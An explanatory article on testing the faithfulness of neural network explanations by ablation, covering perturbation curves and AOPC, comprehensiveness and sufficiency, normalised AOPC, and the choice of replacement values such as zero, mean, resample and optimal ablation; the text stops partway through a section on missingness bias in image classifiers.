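# Testing explanations of neural networks by removing the parts they rank highest

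## Why explanations without an answer key are tested by removal

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Training adjusts those weights automatically until the outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down the rules that result. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Explanations are meant to fill this gap, and they often rank components from the one the model relies on most to the one it relies on least. A component is any part of an input or a model that someone can score and remove, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a sentence or a unit inside the network.

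People act on these rankings. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of a clinician who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. They also describe a developer looking for the misleading cue behind a wrong prediction, where a bad explanation would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. Sometimes the law requires an explanation. A US creditor that refuses a loan must give the applicant its principal reasons, and researchers have proposed using explanation methods to generate those reasons when a machine learning model made the decision.

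Checking a ranking is harder than producing one because there is no ground truth, an independently known answer to which components the model uses. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues observed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would have no reason to estimate it. They were writing about image classifiers, but language models present the same problem, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) still treats true explanations as unobservable in practice. A thesis from the same year, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), notes that researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

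One widely used proxy is to remove the highest-ranked components, run the model again and record how far its performance falls. Researchers then do the same with randomly chosen components. Removing a component, called ablation, means overwriting its value so that its information is gone.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model uses, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing the two. They thought this was dangerous and gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

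Human agreement with an explanation cannot prove that it is faithful, as an example with horse photographs shows. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two highly accurate image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, on a public collection of 9,963 pictures. To recognize horses, the neural network relied on the horse and its rider, while the older model relied mainly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older model's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's classification changed from car to horse.

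If an explanation method had highlighted the horse for both models, a person looking at the two heatmaps (pictures that colour each pixel by its score) would have approved of both and been wrong about the older model. People judge a heatmap by the photograph, which is the same in both cases, but the correct explanation depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made a similar point using an edge detector, a fixed filter that picks out outlines without using a model. They ran it over a few images and got maps strikingly similar to those of some popular explanation methods.

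Language models can write fluent explanations of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. This suggests that a reader's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. It doesn't show that the explanations in those studies were unfaithful, since a model can accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer.

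Jacovi and Goldberg drew strict rules from this distinction. They argued that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also ruled out human-provided correct answers, because a test should work equally well on the model's mistakes and because such answers reflect ideas about what the model should have done. Nor does people's success in using an explanation show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

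Without an answer key, an explanation has to be tested against the model's own behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others. Anyone can check a consequence of that claim by erasing the supposedly important parts and seeing whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test assumes the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. They also expect that no method will be strictly faithful, and ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no.

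Researchers still disagree about how to measure degrees of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues proved that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. For example, one explanation may score higher when the test deletes the selected words, and the other when it keeps only those words. They think the general definition of faithfulness is incomplete and that each test completes it differently.

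### The components that researchers rank

In an image, the components are pixels or small patches of pixels. In a text, they are words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model splits its input into).

A neuron is the smallest unit of a network. It adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. Sharkey and colleagues recount how researchers found single neurons that respond to several different kinds of input, which makes neurons less convenient as components than they would be if each one stood for a single thing.

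Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also contain attention heads. For each position in the text, a head computes how much information to take from other positions. The heads in a layer work in parallel, so a researcher can switch one off and leave the others running, as Kadem and Zheng explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still popular for this kind of experiment, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. Heads pose the same problem as neurons because one head may do several jobs.

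Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It converts an activation vector $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as $b + Dz$, where $b$ is a constant and the columns of $D$ are learned directions called features. A common training objective is to minimise

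$$\|h - b - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z),$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises using too many features at once. Nothing in this objective mentions what the features should mean. People or other models write descriptions afterwards by looking at the texts on which a feature is active.

A good description of a feature does not establish that the model uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, separates several claims that are easy to confuse. A feature may predict whether a text is positive or negative, help an engineer push the model towards positive text, or represent the model's own classification of the text. Evidence that a feature does one of these things is not evidence that it does the others.

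### How components get their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in an input. This can differ greatly from how much the input contributes to the output. For example, if a model computes $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the point where $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 5$, the gradient is 3 for the first input and 1 for the second, so the first ranks higher. But setting the first input to zero would only lower the output from 5.3 to 5, while setting the second to zero would lower it to 0.3.

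In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used images to explain the difference between gradients and contribution scores. Gradients show which changes would make an image more or less car-like to the classifier, but not which parts of the image are evidence for a car. Contribution scores are meant to show that by dividing the output among the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the contribution method that Samek and colleagues favoured, passes the output backwards through the network. Each neuron receives a share based on what it supplied to the layer above, and the final pixel scores add up to the output. Shapley values, borrowed from game theory, also divide up the output, by averaging each input's effect over the possible combinations of other inputs.

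Integrated gradients uses gradients to arrive at a contribution. The user chooses a baseline input $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of information, often a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance covered:

$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

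In the two-input example, with a baseline of zero, this gives 0.3 and 5.

Attention weights require no extra computation, since the model already produces them, and for some years many researchers read them as explanations. Kadem and Zheng describe how confidence in this reading faded in 2019, when Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended words often had little effect.

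These methods frequently disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order). This much disagreement is a reason to test the explanations, but Sarpong and Commey warn that "which method is correct?" is usually an ill-posed question, because each method defines importance through its own choices, such as the baseline.

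### What "unsupervised" covers

An unsupervised explanation is one whose components or scores researchers found without labels that give the right answer. Sparse autoencoder features are the main example of such components. They are appealing because a network may use concepts that no person would have thought to list. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. However, researchers have no list of correct features to check the discoveries against.

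Scores, too, can do without labels, though this takes some work. Most scoring methods need a single number to explain, such as the probability of "cat", and it is the label that picks out the number. A network trained without labels may instead output a vector whose axes have no known meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, got round this with a small wrapper. For an input $x$ they define

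$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle,$$

the inner product of the network's output for $x$ and its output for an altered input $\tilde{x}$. This is a single number, and roughly speaking it measures how much of the original output survives the alteration. Many ordinary scoring methods can then rank the pixels by their effect on it, with the most active parts of the output vector counting most. If the original method's scores add up to the output, the label-free scores add up to the squared length of $f(x)$, apart from a constant.

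The test itself can also work without labels. Samek and colleagues called their removal procedure "a fully unsupervised method during test stage". They computed each heatmap for the class that the network predicted, then tracked how the score of that class fell as they removed parts of the image. The procedure didn't depend on whether the prediction was right, a property that Jacovi and Goldberg later asked for. Other removal tests do need labels. Hooker and colleagues, for instance, measured accuracy, which can't be computed without the correct answers.

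### The inference from removal to use

The argument behind the removal test has three premises:

1. The ranking picks out a set of components.
2. Removal deletes the information in that set and nothing else.
3. Performance then falls further than it does after the removal of an equal number of random components.

The conclusion is that the model used the set.

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, followed this pattern in three language models. They searched for components that become more active as a text becomes more story-like, and kept those with a rank correlation of at least 0.5. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they found 1,211 such sparse autoencoder features, about 0.1% of those available. They removed all of them at once and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token in 394 texts not used in the search.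 Its predictions worsened more on more story-like texts, with a correlation of 0.84. When they instead removed random sets of the same number of features, the correlation averaged 0.04 across ten sets.

Attention heads gave a weaker result in the same model, 0.27 against −0.06, and in GPT-2 small the two heads the search selected did no better than random ones. Liu and colleagues take the successful cases as causal evidence that the selected components contribute to how the model handles narrative. Their claim covers each set as a whole, not its individual members.

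Any of the three premises can fail, and a large drop in performance does not show whether one has. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) calls the result of a head-removal experiment "not self-certifying". Huang audited the removal of single heads from GPT-2 small and found that every check changed the conclusion.

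## From a ranking to a score: removal curves and what they measure

A researcher who removes one set of top-ranked components gets one number, and that number depends on how large a set the researcher chose. A common remedy is to remove the components one after another and record the output each time. Let $f(x)$ be the output of interest for an input $x$, usually the score or probability of the class that the model predicted. The procedure is then:

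1. Score every component with the explanation method.
2. Sort the components from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Run the model on the intact input and record $f(x)$.
4. Overwrite the top-ranked component, run the model again and record the new output.
5. Overwrite the next component too, leave the earlier ones overwritten, and continue until $L$ components are gone.
6. Do this for many inputs and average the results.
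7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with the components in random order.

Plotting the network's output against the share of components removed gives a perturbation curve. Samek and colleagues called the ranked order "most relevant first". If the ranking is good, the curve should fall early and lie below the curve for removing components in random order.

They summarised the curve in a single number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). With $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ removals,

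$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all inputs. AOPC is therefore the average drop in output across the steps, including step zero, where the drop is always zero.

### An example by hand

Suppose a model has five components that contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and its output is their sum, 10. Removing a component subtracts its contribution.

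| Removal order | Total drop after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0, 4, 7, 9, 10, 10 | 40/6 = 6.67 |
| Random, on average | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 30/6 = 5.00 |
| Least important first | 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | 20/6 = 3.33 |

Every order starts at 0 and ends at 10, so the ranking only affects the path in between. A component removed at step $p$ is missing from then on, and its contribution counts in $6-p$ of the six drops. For contributions $c_1, \dots, c_5$ in order of removal, this gives

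$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \sum_{p=1}^{5} \frac{6-p}{6}\, c_p.$$

The first component removed has a weight of 5/6 and the last has a weight of 1/6, so no order scores better than removing components from the largest contribution to the smallest.

Small mistakes in the ranking lower AOPC only slightly, but one serious mistake in an otherwise correct ranking can reduce it to the average for random order. Swapping the top two components lowers AOPC from 6.67 to 6.50. If the ranking instead puts the largest component last and keeps the four smaller ones in the right order, the drops are 0, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 10, and AOPC is 5.00, exactly the random average.

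The size of an explanation's scores doesn't affect its AOPC. An explanation that scores the components 100, 3, 2, 1 and 0 gets the same AOPC as one that gives their true contributions, because both rank the components in the same order.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) show in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that, for any additive model, sorting components by contribution gives the best possible curve, and random order gives a straight line on average. These contributions are also the Shapley values. Sorting by Shapley value is still optimal if the output is an increasing function of a sum, as in logistic regression, but it may not be when components interact in other ways.

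Interactions can also bend the random curve. If a model outputs 10 when at least one of two components is present and 0 otherwise, its output drops by 0, 0 and 10 after zero, one and two removals, whichever component goes first. If it outputs 10 only when both are present, the drops are 0, 10 and 10. Neither curve is the straight line 0, 5, 10, and no ranking can do better than random in either model, although both components matter. A researcher therefore has to measure the random curve on the model under test.

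### Starting from the bottom of the ranking

The procedure also works in reverse. In the least-relevant-first order, a good ranking should leave the output high for as long as possible. A researcher can combine the two orders by measuring the gap between their curves:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(k)}_{\text{least first}}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\text{most first}}) \right) \right\rangle.$$

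This gap equals the AOPC for most relevant first minus the AOPC for least relevant first. In the worked example it is 6.67 − 3.33, or 3.33 after rounding. A random ranking has an average gap of zero, even if the components interact, because the reverse of a random order is also a random order.

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) compared all three orders on images. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first lowered the prediction score faster than removing pixels in random order or removing the lowest-scoring pixels first.

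Many tests with other names follow the same procedure. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) lists word deletion, the masking of top pixels and top-k ablation as variations on it, and warns that they share its flaws. The same is true of the deletion and insertion tests that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018. Their deletion test measures the area under the curve instead of the area over it, so lower is better. Hama and colleagues give the example of an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27. They take this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely fails to recognize the bird.

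The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. If both tests use the same filler for missing pixels, this produces the same sequence of images as removing the least relevant pixels first, but in reverse. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that scores for the two removal orders can therefore be converted into deletion and insertion scores. However, Petsiuk and colleagues continued until they had changed every pixel, while Samek and colleagues stopped much earlier.

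### The test on photographs

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections. ILSVRC2012 mainly contains pictures of objects, while SUN397 and MIT Places mainly contain pictures of scenes. They used one ready-made classifier for ILSVRC2012 and another, trained on MIT Places, for both scene collections.

The components were non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels. To remove a square, the researchers replaced its pixels with random values from a uniform distribution. They removed 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. As a baseline, they removed squares in random order.

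Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution, which projects a network's activations back onto the image, came second and clearly beat random order. Sensitivity maps, which rank pixels by the size of the gradient, did worst. On SUN397, removing regions in the order they gave lowered the classifier's score less than removing regions at random.

Samek and colleagues blamed the mismatch between SUN397 and the classifier's training data. If the classifier never learned to handle images like those in SUN397, the local variations that a gradient measures may have little to do with its decision. The MIT Places images were much like the same classifier's training data, and on them the sensitivity maps beat random order, at least for the first removals. This contrast fits the explanation, but the two datasets may also differ in other ways.

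They also pointed out that the test replaces whole regions with noise, while a gradient describes the effect of only small changes. A poor AOPC is evidence against using sensitivity maps to find the regions a classifier depends on, but it doesn't show that the gradients are wrong.

Even the better methods beat random order by much less on scenes than on objects. Samek and colleagues' explanation was that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so random removals remove some of it too. A narrow lead over random order may therefore reflect how widely the evidence is spread rather than how good the ranking is.

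### Removing the top components and keeping only them

Removing components tests whether the model needs them. It doesn't test whether they are enough for the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a separate measure for each question. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. If $r$ is the set of tokens that an explanation selects from a text $x$, then

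$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

To measure comprehensiveness, the researcher deletes the selected tokens, and a large drop is good. To measure sufficiency, the researcher deletes everything else, and a small drop is good, so a lower "sufficiency" score means the selected tokens are more nearly sufficient.

Many explanations give scores to all tokens and select none. DeYoung and colleagues therefore took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the drops, as in AOPC:

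$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left( f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k) \right).$$

Here $r_k$ contains the tokens up to cutoff $k$, and $|B|$ is the number of cutoffs, which is five. The sufficiency version replaces $f(x \setminus r_k)$ with $f(r_k)$. Keeping the top 20% of tokens is the same as removing the bottom 80%, so this version corresponds to the late part of a curve that removes the least relevant tokens first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes the two measures as the common tests for explanations that highlight words.

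In an additive model, the two measures give the same information. In the worked example, removing the top two components lowers the output by 7, and keeping only those two lowers it by 3. The two drops add up to 10 for any set of components. The measures give different information only when components interact. If either of two components is enough for the full output, the output doesn't drop when one is removed or when only that one is kept, so each is sufficient but not necessary. If the full output requires both, each is necessary but not sufficient alone.

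Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found both patterns in text classifiers, using words that people had marked as evidence. One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but the annotator had marked only one. With just the marked words, the classifier was as confident as before that the comment was an attack. Without them, its confidence fell by only 0.001 because the other attack remained. An explanation that selected the same words would pass the sufficiency test perfectly and fail the comprehensiveness test.

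In another example, the classifier had to judge whether a man who "sits on a couch" could be "laying down" on it. Deleting the marked words lowered its confidence by 0.999, almost the maximum, but keeping only those words lowered it by 0.998. Carton and colleagues thought the marked words should have been enough and that the classifier had not learned the rule a person would apply.

Rankings from explanation methods can also beat chance on one measure and fall below it on the other. DeYoung and colleagues tested several methods on e-SNLI, a dataset where the model decides how one sentence bears on another. Ranking words by attention weight did slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness, the removal test (0.105 against 0.081, with random scores averaged over ten runs), but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.583 against 0.487). LIME, which fits a simple model to the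 network's outputs on altered copies of the input, beat random scores on both measures, with 0.437 for comprehensiveness and 0.389 for sufficiency.

The choice of measure can also favour one type of explanation over another. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared rankings of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases, removing the same number of tokens for each. They made 12 comparisons across two datasets, two models and three scoring techniques. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of them, while phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven. They suggest that phrases include neighbouring words that contribute little to the prediction but make the remaining text more meaningful.

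### Why scores for different models may not be comparable

AOPC depends on the model as well as on the explanation. Samek and colleagues measured AOPC at several points during the training of a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and found that it correlated with the network's performance. They hoped to use this correlation to judge networks without labelled test data. But the dependence on the model complicates comparing explanations of different models, because a higher score could come from a better ranking or from a different model.

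Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrated the problem with toy models small enough to check by hand. Each has four inputs and an output of 1 when all four are present. Trying every removal order gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve:

| How the model computes its output | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Adds contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
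| Adds contributions of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Adds 0.7 if either of two inputs is present, and 0.3 if either of the other two is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Adds 0.7 if both of two inputs are present, and 0.3 if both of the other two are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

Each additive model's own contributions explain it perfectly, but these explanations score 0.75 for one model and 0.90 for the other because the first model spreads its reliance over more inputs. Of the two models with interactions, one needs both inputs of a pair and the other needs only one. Even the worst possible ranking for the first scores 0.65, which is higher than the best possible ranking for the second.

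Edin and colleagues leave out step zero and divide by the number of components. Under their convention, the three orders in the five-component example would score 8, 6 and 4 instead of 6.67, 5.00 and 3.33, so anyone comparing scores from two papers needs to check even the formula.

The limits also vary between inputs to the same model, for instance because inputs differ in length. Suppose the five-component model received 95 more components that contributed nothing. In the original convention, a perfect ranking would score 9.80 instead of 6.67, while random order would still average 5.00. The model uses the same information as before, but with a perfect ranking, most of the steps now come after all of that information has been removed.

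As a remedy, Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score between its limits:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

The limits are specific to one model and one input. A score of 1 means that no removal order does better, and a score of 0 means that none does worse. A perfect explanation therefore gets 1 for either additive model.

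Finding the limits exactly requires trying every order, and a text of 12 words has about 479 million. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one component at a time and keeps only the best few at each stage. Keeping five was enough for most datasets, but AG-News articles required 1,000. Even with five, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes.

They tried this on twelve text classifiers built from older language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but mediocre for the BERT model.

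Rescaling often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of the explanation methods within each model. For comprehensiveness on AG-News, the rank correlation between raw and normalised scores was 0.25 when Edin and colleagues compared models and 0.90 when they compared methods. On longer Yelp reviews, the figures were 0.87 and 0.97. For sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, however, the order of the models did not change.

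Raw AOPC therefore seems adequate for choosing between explanation methods for one model, although Edin and colleagues caution that they have not tested enough models and tasks to be sure. They consider normalisation essential for comparing models and found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared models without it.

Carton and colleagues had proposed a simpler correction five years earlier. They noticed that one classifier predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. The annotators marked nothing in a harmless comment, and this empty explanation scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency (on their reversed scale, where higher is better). They therefore divided comprehensiveness by the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output on no text, and adjusted sufficiency to match. This corrects for a model's default answer but not for how the model combines its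 inputs. All four toy models go from 1 to 0 when every input is removed, so the correction would divide by 1 and leave their unequal limits unchanged.

Researchers still use raw scores for newer language models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed attention layers from Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to reduce the compute they need, and measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of explanations before and after. Removing eight layers from Llama-2 lowered its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions only slightly, from 77.7% to 76.5%, but the comprehensiveness of its LIME explanations fell from 0.282 to 0.112.

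Tropeano and colleagues interpret such declines as a loss of faithfulness, but say the models' lower confidence may be part of the cause. When a model starts out less confident, its confidence has less room to fall, however good the ranking is. Normalised scores could help separate the two explanations. They would not correct for side effects of the removal itself, because their upper and lower limits come from running the model on the same kind of altered inputs as the raw score.

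## What takes the place of a removed part

A researcher who removes a pixel or an attention head from a neural network has to put another value in its place, because the network's calculation still requires a number there. The network processes this replacement like any other value. The choice of replacement determines what information is lost, and the replacement can also add new information.

### Replacing pixels and words

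Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the whole picture and cannot skip part of it, so a removed part has to be filled with something. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) list the usual fillers, including black, random colours, noise and blur, and see no clear justification for treating any of them as neutral.

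| Replacement | What it deletes | What it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour, such as black or the dataset's average colour | Everything in the region | Adds a flat patch with sharp edges |
| Noise | Everything in the region | Adds a texture that photographs rarely contain |
| Blur | Fine detail | Keeps rough shapes and colours |
| Mask token, a special symbol for a hidden word | The word | Keeps the word's position and the length of the text |
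| Deletion of the word | The word and its position | Adds a new sentence, which may have a different meaning |
| Imputation, where a generative model fills the gap | Only what the surroundings do not reveal | Adds whatever the generative model produces |

Blurring an image can remove little information. Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs and could still roughly tell what was in them. Deleting a word can change the meaning of the words that remain. Without "not", the sentence "The film was not good" is still fluent but means the opposite, so a classifier's output may swing from one extreme to the other.

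Imputation produces the most natural-looking inputs, but a generative model may reconstruct a removed horse from the saddle and reins that remain. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) also object, in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, that generated content may look plausible to a person and still differ from the classifier's training data.

Transformers allow cleaner removal because they process a set of tokens. In text, a researcher can block attention to a word so that no other position receives information from it. An image transformer turns each patch of the picture into a token, which the researcher can drop.

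### Replacing activations

The same choice arises inside a network. Let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on the input $x$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several replacements, including these four:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to $a(x')$, its value on another input $x'$ drawn at random from the set.
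- Optimal ablation sets it to the constant $a^*$ that keeps the model's outputs closest to the original ones.

If $f(x; a)$ is the output when the researcher fixes the activation at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two outputs, then

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x; a), f(x)\big).$$

All four replacements remove the activation's information about the particular input. Zero ablation also removes any constant amount the component contributes on every input. Mean ablation keeps that constant, along with anything else the inputs in the set have in common. If they all come from one task, for example, the average may still carry information about the task. Resample ablation inserts the component's actual value from a different input, which may conflict with the rest of the network.

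A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two components. On three equally common inputs, component A has activations of 9, 10 and 11, and component B has activations of −3, 0 and 3. The table gives the average squared change in the output when a researcher replaces one component:

| Replacement | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100.67 | 6 |
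| Mean | 0.67 | 6 |
| Resample | 1.33 | 12 |

For A, the squared changes are 81, 100 and 121 under zero ablation, and 1, 0 and 1 under mean ablation, which inserts 10. A is therefore far more important than B under zero ablation and less important under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the output depends on the large constant that A supplies, but A does little to distinguish one input from another. The optimal constant in this model is the mean, so optimal ablation gives the same results as mean ablation.

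The mean can also be a poor replacement. Suppose a component is −1 on half of the inputs and +1 on the other half, and the next step squares it. The result is always 1, so the component's sign makes no difference. But the component's mean is 0, a value it never takes, so both zero and mean ablation change the result to 0. Optimal ablation would replace the component with 1 or −1, which leaves the result unchanged.

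Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. "Deletion" removes information the model was using. "Spoofing" inserts a value that makes the model respond as if the input were different, or that creates a combination of activations that never occurred in training. They argue that a measure of importance should capture deletion and minimize spoofing.

Optimal ablation replaces a part with $a^*$, the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower loss, because each is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and the expected loss under a mixture is the average of the losses under its constants. Any additional loss under another replacement must come from spoofing, since $a^*$ reveals no more about the input than other constants do. Some spoofing may remain even under optimal ablation, because the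 model may treat every possible value as information about the input.

Li and Janson compared these methods on GPT-2 small by replacing its attention heads and blocks of neurons one at a time. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By their argument, most of the damage that the older methods measured on this task was spoofing.

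They also compared these methods with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement activation from a closely matched input. For the sentence above, the matched input differs only in its names, so the replacement keeps the sentence's structure and removes mainly the identity of the names. Optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.828 for resample, 0.825 for mean and 0.590 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation needs a matched input for every original input. Researchers have to design these matches for each task, and suitable ones may not exist for more general behaviour. Optimal ablation avoids this work, but researchers have to find the constant by gradient descent, separately for each component and task.

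### When altered inputs are unlike the training data

Overwriting part of an input often produces something unlike anything in the training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. Performance may then fall because the model has lost information it needs or because it responds badly to the strange input. Hooker and colleagues argued that a removal test on an ordinary model can't separate these two causes.

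Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought that the objection to strange inputs needed a stronger argument. They wrote that, for a single trained model, the output undoubtedly changed because the researcher replaced some words. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model.

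Hase and colleagues' own objection is that the resulting explanations convey something other than what people expect. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. But the training data contains nothing about these altered inputs, so the model's output on them depends heavily on its prior (the tendencies its design gives it before training) and on the random numbers used to initialise its weights. They therefore call the explanations "socially misaligned".

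They illustrate this with a classifier trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. If a researcher replaces the word with a mask token, the input is the same for every word, and the classifier never saw that input in training. Suppose two copies of the classifier both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9. Removing the word lowers the output by 0.45 in the first copy and by 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "excellent".

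Hase and colleagues then measured how different replacements affected the accuracy of text classifiers. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, with different random seeds, on the sentence pairs of SNLI and on SST-2, a dataset of sentences labelled as positive or negative. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared five replacements on the same tokens. Mask tokens and blocked attention preserved accuracy best. With BERT on SST-2, setting the removed tokens' vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens.

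Imputation gave the lowest accuracy, often more than 10 points below the best method, even though it was the only one of the five to fill the gaps with likely words. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of greater distribution shift, but imputation may have lowered accuracy for another reason, since a likely word can still be the wrong one and point the classifier towards the wrong answer.

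### Missingness bias in image classifiers

Jain and colleagues found that image classifiers can react to the filler more than to what remains of the picture, an effect they call missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, an image transformer of similar size, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches by blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

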